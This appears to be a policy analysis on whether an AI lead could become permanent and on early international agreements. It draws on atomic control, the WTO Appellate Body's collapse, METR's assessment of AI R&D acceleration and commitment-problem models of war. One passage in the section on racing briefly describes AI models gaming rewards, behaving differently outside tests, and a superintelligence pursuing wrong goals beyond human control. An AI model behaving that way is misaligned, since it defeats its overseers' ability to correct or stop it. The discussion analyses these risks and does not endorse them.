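*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares seven proposals from 1944 to 1946, so international control did not fail for lack of ideas. In August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Better terms are therefore very unlikely to have prevented a Soviet bomb.

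Soviet espionage made an agreement harder in two ways. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, so Stalin already had some of the knowledge that the Americans were offering as a final reward. American politicians also became less willing to trust him after Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946. But the spying also meant that openness would have given away less than the United States feared. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that sharing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, and it made this estimate without knowledge of how much the Soviets had already learned.

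Stimson's offer included a promise that none of the three countries would use an atomic bomb without the others' consent. That part might have survived without trust or inspectors, because nobody can drop an atomic bomb in secret. It would have restricted only the United States until 1949, and the Soviet Union too after that, so a country with a temporary monopoly might want such a rule. But the promise mattered most in a war, when it was also most likely to fail, and Washington came to rely on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe.

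The United States stayed ahead of the Soviet Union after its atomic monopoly ended. It had well over a hundred bombs when the Soviets tested their first, and it kept the larger stockpile until the late 1970s. But it lost its safety from atomic attack. A leading state can therefore come to need rules while it is still ahead, so the case for restraint depends less on predicting a complete reversal.

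The United States and the Soviet Union did not ban most nuclear tests until 1963 or limit their missiles until 1972, when both had large arsenals and satellites let each count the other's launchers. This timing is evidence against the idea that a leader gets the best terms while its rival is behind. A rival determined to catch up will refuse any agreement that would keep it in second place, however reasonable the other terms are. China would have the same objection to a treaty that limited everyone's AI development to the present level while the United States has most of the world's compute. It would have less reason to object to a duty to report incidents or give notice of a cut-off, because neither would stop it from catching up.

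### Why the United States wanted a trade court

American negotiators had an easier task on trade, because most other governments also wanted an agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, panels of experts heard disputes between members, but their reports took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block the report against it. The procedure also lacked deadlines, and Congress made reforming the procedure a principal aim of the trade talks that began in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

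The United States had used the GATT dispute procedure more than any other country. In an official statement on the new agreement, available from the International Trade Administration, the American government said that other members had often delayed its cases and blocked reports. It expected to be the plaintiff and wanted judgments that the losing country could not block.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in January 1995, reversed the consensus rule. A panel's report now took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Either side could first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven people who served four-year terms. Three of them heard each case. If the loser did not comply within a reasonable time, the winner could restrict trade with the loser by an amount equal to the damage.

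In return, other governments wanted limits on America's use of Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows Washington to investigate foreign trade practices and punish them with tariffs. Under the new rules, members promised to take disputes over WTO agreements to the WTO rather than decide for themselves who had broken the agreements.

Scholars usually expect powerful states to resist international courts because they have the most freedom to lose. The political scientist Thompson explains the American choice to accept the world trade court by domestic politics. When governments handle an issue through an international organisation, the president speaks for the country and gains influence at the expense of others at home. Confidence must have helped too, since these were the years of what Krauthammer called the unipolar moment. Some senators were already uneasy, however, and in 1994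 Bob Dole obtained President Clinton's support for a panel of American judges to review rulings against the United States. If the panel had found three rulings unjustified within five years, Congress could have voted on leaving the WTO, but Congress never created the panel.

The early results were good for the United States. GAO's *World Trade Organization* (2000), a study by Congress's auditors, examined 42 completed cases involving the country and concluded that it had gained more than it had lost.

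### Rulings against the United States

The United States was also the most frequent defendant. Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, counts 154 cases against it in 25 years, more than against the European Union and China combined. It lost 89 per cent, slightly below the average of 92 per cent for all members. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, so almost every defendant loses most of its cases. The figures show no sign of bias against the United States.

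Many of the rulings that angered Washington concerned its defences against cheap imports. A country may put an extra duty on goods that foreign companies "dump", meaning sell abroad for less than at home. American officials calculated this duty by a method called zeroing, which the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against. Suppose that a steelmaker charges $100 a ton at home and sells ten tons in America at $90 and ten at $110. On average there is no dumping. With zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on each of the cheaper tons but treat the surplus on the others as zero. The total shortfall is then $100 on sales of $2,000, so the steelmaker pays a duty of 5 per cent.

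China joined the WTO in December 2001, and by 2007 it exported more goods than the United States. In 2011 it won an appeal over American duties on subsidised goods. American officials had treated cheap inputs from Chinese companies as subsidies because the state owned the companies. The WTO's Appellate Body held that majority state ownership was not enough, and that a company was a "public body" only if it exercised governmental authority. This is hard to prove when the Communist Party gives its instructions in private. Robert Lighthizer, President Trump's first trade representative, argued that several such rulings had damaged America's ability to resist unfair competition from countries like China (Lighthizer (2020), in *Report On The Appellate of the World Trade Organization*).

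### The American complaints

The full case is in USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), from the office of the US trade representative, and in American statements to the WTO. The main complaints are that the Appellate Body:

- took longer than the 90 days that the treaty allows for an appeal;
- let members whose terms had ended finish their cases without asking governments;
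- reviewed findings of fact, although appeals are limited to law;
- treated its earlier rulings as precedents that panels had to follow;
- created obligations that governments had never negotiated.

American officials see the last of these as a question of sovereignty. The treaty forbids rulings that add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they say this limit protects Americans from rules that Congress has not approved.

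Some of the American complaints about the Appellate Body are plainly right. The treaty limits appeals to 90 days without exception, and many took longer. Kucik, who is not arguing for any government, also finds that the Appellate Body relied heavily on precedent. The complaint about zeroing is stronger still, because the United States had bargained for a clause that required panels to accept national officials' reading of the anti-dumping rules if that reading was permissible. The Appellate Body ruled that no permissible reading allowed zeroing, which left the clause with little effect.

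The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* explains that the court's defenders blame vague treaties and a shortage of resources. A judge applying an ambiguous provision has to choose a meaning, and traders benefit if the next judge chooses the same one. One critic's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) calls the American report "sophomoric" and says the United States chronically breaks WTO rules. This criticism of American conduct may be fair, but it does not answer the charge that the court exceeded its powers.

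China's rise does not fully explain Washington's quarrel with the world trade court. The European Union, Japan, Mexico and other American partners brought many of the zeroing cases, and Washington had begun to object to the court before most Americans saw China as an equal.

### How the court stopped working

The United States could disable the court without leaving the WTO or defying a ruling, because members appoint its judges by consensus and any one government can block an appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to a South Korean judge because it disliked his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. As terms ended, the number of judges fell from seven to three, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained, too few to hear a new appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

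That autumn David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, had drafted a decision that met many of the American complaints. It restated the 90-day limit, barred the court from reviewing facts and said that its rulings were not binding precedents. American officials rejected it, saying that repeating rules the judges had ignored would not make the judges obey them, and that members first had to explain why the judges had done so. This was a reasonable worry, but the refusal also suggests that procedure was not the main American objection.

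A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, and the case stops there. Governments can therefore block panel reports again, a power the United States had worked to abolish. On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the court for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in a case China had brought (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

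By 24 November there had been 102 attempts, and 132 members backed the proposal. The United States cited 56 examples of the court exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. That day it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The duties followed investigations under Section 301, the law that other governments had hoped to restrain in 1995. Talks on reforming the WTO have produced many ideas but so far offer little prospect of agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

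### Why the leader left as its rival rose

The United States valued the world trade court less as China caught up. If a declining leader benefits from rules, it should have valued the court more. Ikenberry's self-binding can help a declining leader only if it still wants to belong to the institutions it built.

The most likely reason is that the United States had only partly declined. By the 2010s it faced enough Chinese competition to want tariffs and subsidies that the rules forbade. But other countries still needed access to its huge market, so it could bargain with them one at a time without a court. The rules had become a greater burden before the United States felt much need for their protection. The same could happen with AI. An American government might keep a treaty on cut-offs while its lead was wide and withdraw as Chinese models caught up, just when the treaty was about to become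 useful. Chinese negotiators know this history and would have reason to offer less for an American signature.

The United States has already lost some of the protection it had in the 2014 case over Chinese rare-earth quotas. In 2023 it won a panel ruling against Chinese tariffs on American goods, but China appealed to the court, which has no judges to hear the case. The US government may consider this loss acceptable in return for its own freedom to impose tariffs. The loss would matter more if China came to have more to withhold than the United States, although even a working court can do little about controls justified on security grounds.

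A disappointed leader can easily abandon rules that depend on regular renewal. The WTO's founders made rulings almost impossible to block but required consensus to appoint judges, so the United States could stop the court by declining to agree to appointments. The *Alabama* tribunal avoided this problem because Britain and the United States needed to agree on it only once, and the Italian, Swiss and Brazilian heads of state chose three of its five members. A treaty on AI could similarly let a neutral official fill any tribunal seat that governments left empty for, say, sixty days. Either country could still ignore a ruling or withdraw, but it would have to do so openly.

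The trade rules still work in part without American support. The European Union, China, Japan, Brazil and others have set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them, so China and the European Union can still get binding judgments against each other. At the November meeting several members urged others to join, but the United States, which did most to create the original court, has not joined.

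## Whether AI could make one country's lead permanent

Britain lost its lead in wireless and the United States lost its atomic monopoly because other countries learned to do what the leader had done. Someone who opposes rules on AI can accept this history and still argue that it doesn't apply to AI. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the country with the best AI also has the best researchers, and it may pull away from rivals that would once have caught up. Its lead would then be permanent, meaning that no rival could ever close it. It would never need the protection of rules it had accepted earlier, and nobody could make it follow them.

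For a permanent lead to come about in this way, three things have to happen in turn:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and each better model speeds it up further.
2. The leader's small lead grows, because its research is now faster than its rivals'.
3. The leader turns the gap into economic or military superiority before anyone else can respond.

### How research could feed on itself

AI research will keep accelerating only if AI raises researchers' productivity faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose developers need six months to double the efficiency of their methods. If each further doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, they complete ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in a little over two years. If each takes 20 per cent longer because the easy ideas have gone, the same ten doublings take 13 years. Nobody has shown which case is more realistic.

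*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, examines two further obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments developers can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks developers could work around them, since better methods have repeatedly made experiments and training more efficient. In that case, the first systems able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

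### Evidence from the developers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is weak evidence of faster research, because a team that writes code ten times as fast may still wait weeks for a training run to finish.

Staff from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying the pace of its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates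 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate could be far off. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

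Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year.

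One doubling of the pace does not show that another will follow. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is the finding most relevant to a permanent lead. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reached a different conclusion about the company's own work, stating in a heading that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in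 which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to a model while slow training runs or harder problems keep the overall pace unchanged, and things may have changed between the two statements. But a chief executive competing for customers and engineers has reason to describe progress generously, and a company writing a safety report has some reason to play down a finding that would bring extra duties. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal safety assessment, while Kavukcuoglu's statement came from an interview.

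Tests of what models can do on their own are also inconclusive. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). METR staff found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where specialists could not agree on whether fully automated research was coming or developers were merely using better software tools. On this evidence, AI is probably already speeding up research at at least one leading company, but whether the effect will compound is still a guess.

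### Whether a small lead would grow

Faster research can widen the gap in ability without putting the follower further behind in time. Suppose the leader's research doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level eight months later. By then the leader has made 16 months of progress at the old pace, twice the original gap. But the follower now also works at double speed and can cover that distance in eight months. If research became ten times as fast, the gap would grow to more than six years of progress at the old pace, and the follower would still be eight months behind. The leader's advantage would be very large but temporary, unless the leader used those months to stop the follower.

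For the follower to fall further behind in time as well, it would have to go through the same stages more slowly. Having less computing power could slow it down in this way. China has plenty of human researchers, but programs that do research run on chips, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Once programs do most of the research, the American advantage in chips becomes an advantage in researchers. This is the best reason to think that AI could differ from earlier technologies.

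The leader must also keep its discoveries to itself. Chinese developers have stayed close partly through published methods and distillation, and spies could steal a model outright. Anthropic's redactions show that at least one company is now trying to withhold what it learns about speeding up research.

So far, Anthropic's faster pace has not visibly left other companies behind. Google, which reported no overall acceleration, released a model in October that tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capability index. Mantell and Stewart say this was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. They also put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. However, these comparisons cover released models, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only if one includes models it has kept for its own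 use. A rival may therefore be further behind than the public rankings suggest and have no reliable way to find out.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers how a lead in AI might become economic dominance without any fighting. An ordinary economy cannot quickly add workers, which limits its growth. If AI and robots can do most jobs, a country can use its output to build more AI and robots. A larger economy can then grow faster than a smaller one, so the leader would pull further ahead each year.

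The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world's by 3 per cent, the American share would reach 90 per cent in about 14 years. If other countries began to grow as fast after two years, the American share would level off at about 35 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would be unlike anything in the history of large economies, but even that would not bring a permanent lead unless other countries were denied access to the AI technology for a decade or more.

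Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that a lead in one part of AI brings a lead in the others. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, he expects an uneven form of "AI bipolarity", in which American companies provide the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, with separate ones for inventing the best model, adopting AI in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy.

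In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain why adoption is slow. They find that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations still rely mostly on simple statistical models, decades after researchers invented better ones. One reason is that complex systems can fail in ways that testing did not reveal. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accepted that AI's abilities would keep improving quickly, but argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on changes in people and organisations.

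These are good replies to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Even a superintelligence would need power stations and factories, which people would have to approve and build. The replies are less convincing about cyberattacks, because an intelligence agency can use a better hacking tool as soon as it has one, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

Superior AI would not necessarily enable a country to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create impenetrable missile defences. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence's efforts. They reply that people may be as unable to judge this as gorillas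 would be to predict how humans could defeat them. That is a reason to assign the danger some probability, but it does not indicate how much.

A permanent lead looks unlikely but possible. The evidence is strongest that AI could speed up research, weaker that a lead would grow, and weakest that rivals would be unable to respond in time.

### What the belief does even if it is false

A government that expects a permanent lead sees little use in rules. In an essay quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen opposed AI safety regulation, arguing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Anyone who accepts this will consider almost any delay in developing AI too dangerous. If the permanent lead never comes, the country will have rejected agreements that it later needs.

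The belief affects the follower differently. If Beijing thinks that falling a year behind would be permanent, it has reason to steal models, hide its own progress and cut safety tests. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that it is. But they warn that the story could push China into such a race. American officials would then take China's reaction as proof that they had been right.

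Both governments also have a motive for preventive action, acting against a rival now for fear that it will be stronger later. American chip controls are already a mild form of this. More drastic forms would include hacking a rival's laboratories, sabotaging its data centres or blockading Taiwan.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other's AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take such a risk again if it saw a rival's models rapidly improving themselves. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win.

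### Why a promise of restraint may not help

The leader could try to calm the follower by promising not to abuse its advantage. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon explains why this may fail. Two states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to a damaging war, but they may face a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to respect the settlement once it no longer has to. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. A sudden jump in one country's AI capabilities would be such a shift.

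Suppose two countries are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 20 arrive now and 80 later. They are evenly matched today. Each would lose 20 by fighting, and the winner would take all the benefits, so each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting now. The follower thinks the leader will soon pull away, and that the follower's chance of winning a later conflict will fall to 10 per cent. Fighting over the remaining 80 would then bring the follower 0.1 × 80 − 20 = −12, so it would not fight, and the leader could keep all 80.

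The leader can hand over at most 20 today, which is less than the 30 the follower expects from a conflict. Both would be better off if the follower received 40 in total and the leader 60. But half of the follower's 40 would have to come later, when the leader would have no reason to hand it over. The follower therefore attacks, even though both countries know of a better outcome.

Now suppose that an agreement slows the change, so that the follower would still have a 40 per cent chance of winning a later conflict. It could then expect 0.4 × 80 − 20 = 12 from fighting later, and the leader would have to concede at least that much. With the 20 available today, the follower gets 32 and prefers peace. In this example, limiting the shift in power prevents a war that a promise of good behaviour would not.

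The losses from fighting matter just as much. If each side would lose 60 in a conflict, and a nuclear war would take at least that much, the follower could expect −10 from starting one and would accept almost anything instead. Each side would lose much less from sabotage that the victim cannot easily trace. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead Washington and Beijing to attack each other's data centres with software than to start a war deliberately, though such attacks could lead to war.

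### A race that could harm both sides

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence or provoke a war by racing, and that people could lose control of AI altogether. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they want, but a model can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not intend. A model that behaves well in tests may also behave differently elsewhere. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goals, people might be unable to stop it, and it would matter little which country had built it.

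A race makes losing control of AI more likely because developers can build a powerful model faster if they do not have to make it safe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. One careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, however careful the others are.

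Some people see the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should push hard for a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. This is a serious argument, since a lead of years would give the country time to pause, unlike a lead of days. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China takes no preventive action while the United States pulls away, and if Washington then uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

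Another problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that it needs a much larger lead than the United States had in 2026, when its models were four to eight months ahead of China's. A three-month pause would use up much of that lead, and if research sped up, China could make more progress during the pause. The United States could probably get a large enough lead only by racing in the way that increases the danger.

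### The case for agreeing early

Ordinary rules, such as a duty to give notice before cutting off foreign users, can still be worthwhile if there is a modest chance of a permanent lead. In the earlier example of a forty-year rule, a state that lost its lead after ten years was the weaker side for 0.55 of the rule's discounted lifetime, and the rule was worthwhile if that share exceeded 0.40. A one-in-ten chance that the lead never ends lowers the expected share to about 0.50. If a tenth of reversals also leave the rival with a permanent lead and no reason to comply, the threshold rises to 0.43, and the rule is still worthwhile. If the rival's compliance were unchanged, the rule would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of keeping the lead forever exceeded 27 per cent.

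Such rules would be little help to a country that had permanently lost, though, because the winner could ignore them, so an agreement to prevent a permanent lead has to take effect before anyone has one. The table shows how the odds affect each government's interest in such an agreement. A permanent lead is worth 1 to the country that has it and −2 to the other, since the harm of being dominated is probably greater than the benefit of dominating. A war or a loss of control is worth −10 to both, and an agreement that prevents all these outcomes is worth zero. All the figures are illustrative.

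| Situation | Chance of a permanent American lead | Chance of a permanent Chinese lead | Chance of disaster | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, ignoring disaster | 10% | 4% | 0% | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| Early | 10% | 4% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| Later, with the United States pulling away | 30% | 1% | 1% | +0.18 | −0.69 |

In the early case, the United States is more than twice as likely as China to win, but a disaster risk of only 1 per cent is enough to make it prefer the agreement. If it pulls far ahead, it prefers to race, even though the risk of disaster is the same, because it no longer has the selfish reason to agree that came from not knowing who would win. By then China wants the agreement more than ever but has less to offer in return.

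The agreement must also be hard to cheat on. If China might secretly race and gain a permanent lead while the United States kept its word, each percentage point of that risk would lower the agreement's value to the United States by 0.02. In the early case, where racing is worth −0.08, the agreement stops being better than racing once the risk reaches 4 per cent. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect better methods eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. That would make it harder to enforce a ban, and harder for a leader to stop others from developing superintelligence without policing the whole world.

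An exchange of safety research needs less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI. But some research on making models obey could also make them more useful, so the two governments would have to choose what to share.

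Leaders of American AI companies have made the more ambitious request that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories of their statement, reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, include the head of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of OpenAI and Google. They have commercial reasons to want a common limit, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. But they also see evidence inside their companies that American and Chinese officials do not routinely see.

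That evidence could end the early period in Washington before it ends in Beijing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers did not learn this until November. If American research began to move further ahead of China's, American officials could ask the companies how fast their research was advancing, while Chinese officials would have to rely on rumours, spies and published tests of older models. The two governments could more easily agree on a duty to report a sharp acceleration in AI research before it happened in either country.
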